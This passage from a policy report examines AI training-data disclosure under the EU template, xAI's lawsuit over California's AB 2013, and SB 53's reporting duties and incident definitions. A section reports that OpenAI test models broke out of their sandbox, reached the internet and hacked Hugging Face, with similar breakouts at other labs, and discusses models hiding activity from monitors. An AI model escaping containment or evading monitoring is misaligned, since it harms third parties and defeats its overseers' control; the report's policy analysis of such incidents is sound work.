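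A developer can also earn high grades while disclosing little. Bria AI reported that it had trained its Bria 3.2 image model only on licensed data, for which the template requires few details. Bria received a B+ for transparency and an A for usefulness without having to name its suppliers. The grades measure how well a developer followed the template, so a company that keeps its licensed sources secret can score higher than one that reveals half of its scraped domains.

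### The domains nobody lists

By August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found no developer that identified the websites it had crawled. OpenAI's September summary also omitted them. This is the clearest case so far of developers declining to make a disclosure that the EU requires. They kept withholding the list even after the Commission could fine them for it, so their conduct doesn't show that they can tolerate the exposure that publishing it would bring.

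Developers have at least as much reason to fear lawsuits as to fear rivals. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and a published list of scraped sites would give thousands of other sites evidence for similar claims. Developers also left out details that had less to do with the design of their datasets, which copyright holders could use but rivals would gain little from. Most named Common Crawl but not the edition they had used, which would let anyone look up the pages it contains. Mistral did not name its crawlers, so website owners can't tell which ones to block.

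If developers leave out lists of their data sources mainly because of legal risk, the omission is weak evidence about whether they would tolerate inspection. An inspector enforcing a limit on training compute would not need to know which newspapers a company had scraped, and could promise not to share anything learned by accident. A developer might still worry that a court would order the inspector to hand over the records.

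### Too little or too much

Rights holders complained as soon as the template appeared. In *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025), the European Federation of Journalists joined media and creative groups in criticising its lack of detail. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future credits the Commission with adopting the think tank's categories of data, but objects that it replaced precise figures for size and composition with broad ranges.

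In *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution of 10 March, the European Parliament sided with rights holders and called for an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training. Under its proposal, if a developer failed to provide full transparency, courts would presume that it had used the disputed work unless it proved otherwise. The resolution is not binding, but such a presumption would give developers less reason to withhold the list, because doing so would no longer protect them from lawsuits.

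Developers argue that the details are trade secrets. XM's *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency*, a news analysis from before the template existed, quotes Matthieu Riouf, chief executive of the image-editing company Photoroom: "It would be a dream come true to see my competitors' datasets." He compares the data to the part of a recipe that the best chefs don't share. This is a fair argument against publishing the full mixture, but it applies much less to a template that leaves out the proportions and the filtering.

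Parliament answered that identifying third-party content does not in itself reveal a trade secret. This is convincing for a single work, since the existence of somebody else's novel is not the developer's secret, but less convincing for a complete list. EU law can protect a combination of items even if each item is publicly known, and a list of the millions of works a developer had chosen to keep would show a rival the results of expensive filtering. A list of the top 10 per cent of domains falls somewhere between the two, because it reveals which sites a developer collected data from but not which works it kept.

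The Commission defends its template as a compromise between these interests. It required specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights, and set the level of detail separately for each source. It required the most disclosure for public datasets because their contents are already public. In July 2026 the Commission repeated in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) that summaries should include the top 10 per cent of domains, and promised to check summaries against the template and revise the template if necessary.

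This reasoning about secrecy is sound, but the compromise has not yet given rights holders what it was supposed to, because developers leave out the domain list. Even full compliance would not satisfy some critics. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that accountability also requires knowledge of the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset. The Commission kept developers' curation methods out of the template to protect similar information.

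Developers can answer rights holders without publishing everything. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell a rights holder on request whether they scraped a particular domain. Parliament suggested that a trusted intermediary, such as the EU's Intellectual Property Office, could notify rights holders when developers use their work. Developers would then give the intermediary a detailed record that their competitors would not see. This arrangement would be a closer precedent for treaty inspection than the public summary, but the Commission has so far promised only to explore additional mechanisms.

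## xAI's lawsuit over California's training-data law

California also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. Three days earlier xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop him from enforcing it. In Europe xAI had only declined to sign two chapters of a voluntary code. A disclosure that a developer sues to block does not meet the test for tolerable exposure, so the case is direct evidence of one that xAI would not accept without a challenge.

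### What the law requires

The text of the law is in California's *Civil Code section 3111*. It covers any generative AI system offered to Californians, paid or free, if the developer released or substantially modified it on or after 1 January 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its own website, covering twelve topics:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
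- how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
- the number of data points, which may be in general ranges, and their types;
- whether the data include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, personal information, or aggregate consumer information;
- whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and for what purpose;
- when the developer collected the data and first used them;
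- whether it used synthetic data.

The law has no exception for trade secrets. It exempts only systems used solely for security, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and national security systems available only to federal agencies. It also makes no allowance for small companies or open models (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

California's law requires less detail than the EU template in most respects, since developers do not have to list the domains they scraped, but it may require more detail about licensed data. A developer that bought a collection of legal briefs from a law firm could tick a box on the EU template, but read literally, the California law would require it to name the firm as the source or owner.

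AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. According to Popular AI, a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to do so.

### The property argument

xAI set out its case in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed on 16 January. The injunction would have stopped Bonta from enforcing the law against xAI until the court decided the case.

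xAI argues that a model is only as good as its data, and that a developer gains an advantage by finding sources its rivals lack. One of its examples is legal data. Many developers would think of using the courts' own websites, but fewer might use Justia, a legal information site, or assemble their own collection of briefs on common legal questions. If a rival learned of such a source, it could collect the same material. xAI says the size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them are trade secrets too, because they would show a rival what its own training lacks. The company makes employees sign confidentiality terms, limits who can see the datasets and for how long, and rehearses its response to break-ins.

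The constitutional argument then has four steps:

1. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and the Supreme Court held in the Monsanto case that trade secrets can be property.
2. The value of a trade secret lies in the owner's right to keep others from knowing it. Publication destroys that right completely.
3. AB 2013 forces publication and offers no compensation.
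4. California therefore can't enforce it against xAI.

xAI adds that it would win even under the less absolute test that courts often apply to regulation, which weighs the owner's reasonable expectations, the economic loss and the character of the government's action. It began developing models in the spring of 2023, months before anyone introduced the bill, and the law reaches back to releases from 2022. It says publication would mainly benefit its competitors, because consumers judge a model by how well it works.

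In March 2026 xAI made a broader version of this argument to the Supreme Court in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which supported drug manufacturers challenging an Oregon law that required them to disclose the reasons for their prices. Its best precedent was *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court protected tobacco companies from having to reveal their secret ingredients. Tobacco is dangerous and heavily regulated, so if its makers can keep their ingredients secret, a chatbot company would seem to have at least as good a claim.

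The Monsanto decision helps xAI less than the company's briefs suggest. The Supreme Court found no taking of data Monsanto had submitted after it knew the terms. xAI released Grok-1 and Grok-2 before Newsom signed the bill, but it released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, when it knew a duty to publish was coming. Its claim is therefore strongest for its oldest models, whose data a rival would probably want least, although the newer models may reuse some of those data. Unlike Monsanto, xAI had no express promise of confidentiality from the government. It relies on general trade-secret statutes, which protect owners against theft and misuse but contain no promise that the state will never require disclosure.

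The law also requires less than xAI fears on two of its three alleged secrets, the size of its datasets and how it cleans them. A developer may give the size in general ranges, and it must say whether and why it cleaned the data, but not how. xAI has a much better case on the third, its data sources, because a rival could act on the name of an unusual source without learning anything else.

### Compelled speech and vague terms

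The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, which applies to facts as well as opinions. Under the strictest test, a law that compels speech survives only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. xAI argues that the training-data law must meet this test. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied the same test to a California law requiring social media companies to report how they moderate content. xAI says the training-data law would fail even a more lenient test, because consumers learn more about a model from published test results than from a list of the data used to train it.

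xAI also objects that the law exempts aviation and security systems but not, for example, models for creative writing. It regards this as favouring some viewpoints over others. That is a stretch, since the exemptions concern what a system is for and not what it says.

The complaint about vagueness is stronger. The law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI says it can't tell whether a high-level summary means 100 words or 100 pages. A developer that trained on 10 billion web pages containing 12 trillion tokens would have 10 billion data points if each page counts as one, or 12 trillion if each token does. A cautious developer might disclose more than the law requires, while one that wanted to reveal little could choose whichever definition let it disclose less.

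### Why the judge refused the injunction

California replied that the law does not require companies to disclose any trade secrets. MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026) reports that Bonta also argued that the required summaries contain only factual and commercial information and that the law gives developers enough guidance. According to what xAI told the Supreme Court, the state also argued that an AI company should have expected more regulation even though the technology was new.

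Federal district judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. He first rejected the state's argument that xAI lacked standing. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement because it had only partly complied and the state would not rule out enforcement. The day before the ruling, Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2026) reported xAI's complaint that the state still hadn't properly said whether it planned to act.

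The property claim failed because xAI had not identified a specific secret. The Ninth Circuit requires a company to describe its trade secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field. According to PPC Land, Bernal found that xAI had instead described what AI developers in general might do. It had acknowledged that many of them use overlapping datasets, and had not alleged that its own were unique, much larger or smaller than its competitors', or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, so xAI may still prove with better evidence that its own are.

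xAI can't describe a secret in a public complaint without giving it away, but courts have ways around this. One is the protective order, which xAI mentions in its own motion. In a suit that authors brought against OpenAI, and in other cases, judges have used these orders to restrict who may see a developer's training data and what they may do with it. xAI could have asked to show the judge one unusual source under similar restrictions. Its failure to describe any secret precisely may mean that it has few to protect, or only that its lawyers thought the general argument was enough at this stage.

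xAI came closer to winning on speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces much of the reasoning. Bernal held that the law probably concerns commercial speech, because it gives people information about a product they may decide to use. A customer might want to know, for instance, whether a model's training included certain medical data. The state therefore had to pass only an intermediate test, by showing that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning under that test once both sides produced evidence, but an injunction requires a likelihood.

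On vagueness, Bernal observed that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty. He also held that the list of twelve topics clarifies the phrase "high-level summary". He left open whether the disclosure duty covers only the data used to train a model or all the data used in developing it, which creates uncertainty for a company that tests many datasets but keeps few of them.

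### The appeal

xAI appealed on 17 March, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that supports the law. In July the state told the Ninth Circuit that the summaries were "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported. Several groups filed briefs on the state's side. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for relaxed review of laws that help accurate product information reach consumers, and says xAI has not shown an undue burden.

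Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, compares the summary to an ingredient label and stresses that developers don't have to hand over their datasets, algorithms or source code. The comparison is fair for most of the twelve topics but weaker for the first, the data's sources, because an ingredient label lists tomatoes without naming the farm that grew them. xAI argued similarly in its September reply brief that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect.

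The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Meanwhile, Bernal has paused the case in his own court, and developers still have to post their summaries.

The appeal concerns only whether to block enforcement against xAI while the lawsuit continues, so a decision for either side need not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI also faces an unhelpful precedent from 2025, when the Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's drug-pricing law. The court treated the disclosures as commercial speech and found that companies in a highly regulated industry could not reasonably expect to keep such secrets. Bernal relied on that decision in his analysis of speech, and xAI tried to have it overturned in a brief to the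 Supreme Court. xAI has some room to distinguish its property claim, because AI was much less regulated than medicine when the company started.

### What developers posted

xAI published a short disclosure of its own on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued. In its motion it describes this as a precaution that reveals no trade secrets, and cites the company's general AI safety framework as the document that contains it. Popular AI says that it names broad groups of data, including public internet data and material from third parties.

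OpenAI's page is similar. It describes the data for all the company's systems together, under headings such as public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018. The California page would not show a competitor how the data differed from one model to the next. OpenAI's European summaries are more useful to a rival because they cover particular models.

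Anthropic has also posted a disclosure under the law, according to CAIDP. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that the law is not too burdensome, citing a model card (a document describing a model and its tests) that Google published for Gemini 3.5 Flash and comparable documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Those documents may show that companies can write about their models in public, but a company can describe a model's abilities at length without saying where its data came from.

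xAI has published roughly the same kind of information as OpenAI and has continued to offer Grok. It has shown that it tolerates naming broad categories of data, but would rather sue than risk California later requiring it to name individual sources publicly. OpenAI's page also stops at categories, so it gives little sign that OpenAI would accept fuller disclosure either.

### Why a confidential filing is different

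Nearly all the harm xAI describes comes from competitors, and it complains that AB 2013 gives it no way to mark information as confidential. A confidential filing would leave its trade secrets intact, so most of its property argument would no longer apply. California's SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, and LawAI, a legal research institute, calls such provisions a "safety valve" that can reduce the risk of claims like xAI's.

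The speech argument also changes when a company reports to officials instead of the public. Bernal treated AB 2013 as a duty to address the public directly, and distinguished that from a duty to report to the government. A company might still object to reporting to the government, and xAI told the Supreme Court that it doesn't wish to communicate about its trade secrets with the public "(or really anyone)". But that brief was about publication, and xAI's conduct in Europe suggests that it can accept confidential reporting. By signing the safety chapter of the EU code, it agreed to give the AI Office a confidential description of how it trains its largest models and on what data.

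The suit also gives no evidence about training compute. xAI's motion mentions computing only to explain that building a model takes thousands of chips and weeks of processing. xAI does not claim in the motion that its compute totals are trade secrets, and it had no reason to, because AB 2013 does not require developers to publish them.

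## California's SB 53 and its first year of filings

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is an AI safety law that took effect on 1 January 2026, the same day as the state's training-data law, which xAI is fighting. Unlike that law, SB 53 routes the most sensitive reports to a state agency in confidence and lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

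### Who has to comply

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Its stricter duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose yearly revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million.

The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 and the law applies. A company that downloads someone else's frontier model and fine-tunes it with 10^22 operations is probably not covered, because the threshold applies to the computing that the developer itself has used or intends to use. The definition doesn't mention computing used to generate synthetic data, which the EU tells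 developers to count, so the same model could have a lower total under California's law than under the EU's rules.

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct:

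- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape from the control of the developer or user.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a widely used explainer, lists the death toll and the three kinds of conduct as alternatives. The statute requires both the death toll and at least one of the three kinds of conduct, which makes the category much smaller.

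### Public and confidential duties

| Document | Who owes it | Who receives it | When | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days, with reasons | How the company sets risk thresholds, tests models, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights and handles incidents |
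| Transparency report | All frontier developers | The public | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Website, contact, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions |
| Extra part of the transparency report | Large frontier developers | The public | Same | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, other steps taken under the framework |
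| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery | Date, reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement, whether it involved internal use |
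| Urgent notice | All frontier developers | Police or another appropriate authority | Within 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The incident |

The public documents contain little that a competitor could copy. The framework describes a company's approach to safety, and a developer can explain that it restricts access to its weights without disclosing how its network is laid out. A small frontier developer's transparency report gives little more than basic product information.

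The internal-use summaries matter more, because they cover models that nobody outside the company can examine. Suppose a developer starts using a model in its own research on 1 February and releases it on 1 August. On the default schedule, it might send summaries at the end of March and the end of June, so the state would hear about the risks twice before any customer saw the model. But developers have considerable freedom, because the law requires a summary of "any assessment" without setting how often they must do one. A large developer must still follow the commitments in its own framework.

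The Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster-response agency, must protect internal-use summaries from intruders and restrict them to staff with a specific need to see them. These summaries, incident reports and whistleblowers' reports are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets citizens request government documents. The statute's protections are roughly those the trade associations wanted from the Commerce Department in 2024.

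Incident reports and whistleblowers' reports are confidential, but the agency and the attorney general may share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets and security. The sharing clause does not mention the internal-use summaries, so the Legislature apparently meant fewer people to see them.

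### Black bars and omissions

A frontier developer may redact documents it publishes under SB 53 where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A California State Senate press release presented the redaction provision as a way to protect companies' intellectual property.

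No official approves redactions in advance, and SB 53 does not expressly give the state a right to ask for the unredacted version. The rule that developers keep the originals for five years would mainly help the attorney general in a lawsuit.

As in the EU code, the redaction rule covers only published documents. Nothing in the statute lets a developer redact trade secrets from what it sends to the Office of Emergency Services.

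A developer may seldom need to redact anything, because the law mostly requires summaries. Suppose a company gives its model 40 tasks related to biological weapons and the model succeeds at three. If the company published the full test report with the tasks blacked out, it would have to justify the redactions. It could instead write that the model offered limited help and stayed below the company's threshold, without having to justify what it left out. The summary would reveal less, though it would look more open. The number of redactions would therefore be a poor measure of how much developers withheld in the first year, and a document without redactions is weak evidence that its developer tolerates exposure.

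### No compute figure and no data summary

SB 53 uses a compute threshold to determine which developers must comply, but it does not require them to report their training compute. They also do not have to include training time, number of chips, energy use, parameter count or dataset size in any of the public or confidential documents. SB 53 does not require a summary of training data either, because a separate law, AB 2013, covers that.

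SB 53 does not require developers to tell the state when they pass its threshold. Each company determines for itself whether the law applies, whereas Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act both required developers to report models above their thresholds. Outsiders may not be able to tell from a company's publications whether the law applies to it, because the transparency report can be part of a longer model card, and large companies often publish model cards for smaller models too.

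The Legislature seems to have recognized the difficulty. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether people other than the developer could verify which developers are covered.

SB 53's filings would be almost useless to an inspector enforcing a limit on training compute, because at most they would show that a particular model used more than 10^26 operations. They are better evidence about safety tests, internal use and accidents, which an agreement might also cover.

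### What the small fines imply

Only the attorney general can sue over a breach of the disclosure duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The penalty applies to large frontier developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make false or misleading statements, fail to report an incident, or break their own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

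A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and 0.005 per cent for one with $20 billion. The EU's maximum fine for the larger company is about 600 times as high.

Low fines make compliance stronger evidence that a developer can tolerate disclosure. If a large developer sent none of its four quarterly summaries, and a court counted four violations, the developer would owe at most $4 million for the year. A developer that expected the summaries to cost it $50 million in lost secrets would lose less by paying the fines. Not filing would also bring bad publicity and invite a harsher law, so the comparison isn't exact, but a company that files under SB 53 probably expects to lose much less than one that files to keep its access to the European market.

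It is unclear who has filed incident reports, because the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anything about them until 2027, when it must begin issuing an annual report with anonymised totals. Those totals may not hide companies' identities well. The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies passed its similar thresholds, and if an accident had been in the news, readers could easily guess which company was involved.

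### The first frameworks and the complaint about OpenAI

The frameworks that leading developers published under SB 53 add little to what was known about the exposure they can tolerate, because these companies had voluntarily published similar documents for years. Anthropic published a framework written for SB 53 in December 2025, covering weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control. xAI's framework, from the end of that month, also contained its short disclosure under AB 2013. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests for dangerous abilities, dates from 2023. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claimed to do, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes published safety frameworks as an emerging consensus among American and foreign regulators.

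SB 53 now requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and the state can fine it for a breach.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of such a breach in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception or sabotage, and OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI denied any breach. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, and it did not think this model did. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

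OpenAI's reading was possible, and the law excuses statements about compliance that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith. It is unclear whether the attorney general ever investigated. Other developers could conclude from the episode that vague commitments are safer, since the Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published fairly specific ones. A company that promised to apply "appropriate safeguards" would be much harder to accuse.

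*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, is broadly favourable to SB 53. It argues that governments may lock in bad policies if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they act late, and that SB 53 eases this dilemma by making companies produce evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasoning, and government bodies verify what they say. California still has to make several choices, including how much detail the companies' frameworks should contain.

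SB 53 provides for little verification. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law gives it no power to enter a building, test a model or question a company's engineers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, says that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The critique is right about the text of the law. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers partly concede the point, saying that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

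Some of the Carnegie writers also have ties to the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the state working group whose recommendations SB 53 follows, and has since joined Anthropic. Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Both finished their work on the report before changing jobs, but a group with these ties was unlikely to conclude that the whole design was a mistake.

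Besides what developers report, the state can get information from the public and from the companies' employees. Any member of the public can report a critical safety incident, and the Office of Emergency Services may review those reports. Employees are likely to know more. Those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents may go to the attorney general if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger. Developers may not punish them for doing so or use contracts to prevent it. Contractors have no such protection under the act, because lawmakers removed them from the bill.

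### How OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain them), reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a months-long breakout by OpenAI's agents preceded the hack. OpenAI itself disclosed the event, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

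The hack was close to the kind of accident that people had in mind when they called for a frontier AI law, but no developer had to report it to California. The state said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gets at a frontier model's weights without authority, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
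2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, and does so in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

OpenAI plainly lost control of its models. But the hack damaged computer security and apparently injured nobody, so it doesn't fit the loss-of-control category or the one on model weights. An unsupervised cyberattack can qualify as a catastrophic risk, but it would also have to cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties.

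Only the deception category might have applied, because it requires no injury. But breaking out of a sandbox is not necessarily deceptive. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that the models found a weakness in the sandbox and used it without misleading anyone. A lawyer for the state could answer that models able to escape and attack another company have clearly demonstrated a higher risk, and that hiding their activity from OpenAI's monitors would be deceptive. The answer depends on what the models did to avoid notice. The state's conclusion looks correct for the other three categories.

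The law could still cover the hack even though it happened during testing inside the company, since the incident form includes a question about whether an event involved internal use. It is less clear whether the law covers a model still in training. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model that escaped halfway through its training run might not yet qualify, even though its developer would already count as a frontier developer.

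The high threshold was deliberate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers two and a half weeks before Newsom signed the bill, lists the changes made to address opponents' concerns. One change limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. The section on whistleblowers still has some broader wording, under which the theft of model weights also counts if it damages property.

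Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted without a user's request, even if no harm occurred. The Hugging Face hack would probably have qualified, which supports Wiener's argument, though he has an interest in defending his own bill.

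European rules produced a different result, since OpenAI reportedly notified the EU of the hack. But *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes two earlier incidents in 2026. OpenAI did not report the first, which occurred in May and involved RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about the second, a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute suggests that uncertainty about what the Act covers may be part of the reason.

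OpenAI's openness about the Hugging Face hack is limited evidence that it tolerates having its accidents exposed. Hugging Face was a well-known company that could have disclosed the hack itself, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping it quiet. OpenAI was less forthcoming about RubyGems.

### What the industry got removed

The Hugging Face gap was one result of two years of lobbying over how much developers should have to do. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic asked for amendments, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, which contrasts with xAI's later lawsuit. Eight of California's representatives in Congress opposed it, an unusual step for a state bill, and Newsom vetoed it.

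SB 53 was the smaller replacement, and Anthropic publicly supported it. Constantin recalls that OpenAI fought it. In August 2025, OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU code or had a safety agreement with the federal government. The final act includes a narrow version of that idea, which lets the Office of Emergency Services accept incident reporting under an equivalent federal rule.

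Among trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA opposed it unless lawmakers amended it.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) | State recommendations (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Independent audit every year | None required | Independent testing and verification at every stage |
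| Before and during training | Safety and security measures in place before training starts | No specific duty to report or test | Covered by the independent testing |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No duty | Verified shutdown protocols; state may order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Wider reporting |
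| Maximum fine | 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation | Not specified in the governor's announcement |

SB 1047's fines for a model that cost $100 million in computing could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The changes to SB 53 itself are more revealing, because lawmakers made them one at a time. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces successive versions of the bill, shows that one version would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have judged whether the developer had substantially followed its safety protocol, and sent the attorney general a high-level summary exempt from public records requests. Lawmakers removed the audit requirement and a duty to describe testing procedures "in specific detail". They also cut the maximum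 fine from $10 million to $1 million, and moved assessments of internal use from the public documents to the confidential ones.

Sending the state a summary of the internal-use assessments, instead of making them public, addressed an objection to public exposure and is the clearest sign of what developers would tolerate. xAI made a similar distinction between regulators and the public in its lawsuit over AB 2013, as did the Commission when it gave the AI Office exact figures and everyone else rough ones.

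Dropping the audit is more worrying for anyone who hopes to inspect AI companies. The attorney general would have received only a high-level summary, so developers' main exposure would have been to the auditor, who would have needed to see internal records. The change may show that developers could accept telling the state about their safety practices but not having someone check, though they could also have objected to the cost of audits or the risk that an adverse finding would lead to a fine or a lawsuit. The committee's analysis does not specify which opponent wanted which change. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise attributes the weakening of the law to technology lobbying in general.

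### New York, Illinois and a national law

New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, but kept the 72-hour deadline. According to AI Law Tracker, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law, SB 315, came in 2026. Each additional state law also creates another set of confidential files. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange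 these files through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Developers might then have to trust officials in states where they never filed.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws, John Bailey argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. His support is notable because the institute generally favours free markets. SB 53's first year fits his argument in one respect, since the law's broad duties survived a year of rapid change while its narrow definition of an incident failed its first serious test.

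By the summer of 2026, at least one large developer preferred a national version of these laws to a growing number of state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a blueprint that a frontier developer, apparently OpenAI, proposed in June. Under this plan, Congress would write the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop states from adding to them. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would become the main evaluator of the most advanced models and would measure how far AI had begun to improve itself.

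A developer's offer to adopt SB 53 nationwide shows that the developer could tolerate the law. But the offer was conditional on ending stricter state laws, so it is weaker evidence of how much more the developer would accept.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI went further on 21 August 2026, about a month after the Hugging Face hack, and called on California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to Constantin, it was the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law.

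OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models while developers were still training or evaluating them. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and protect every stage of development against models that try to get around internal security. OpenAI proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

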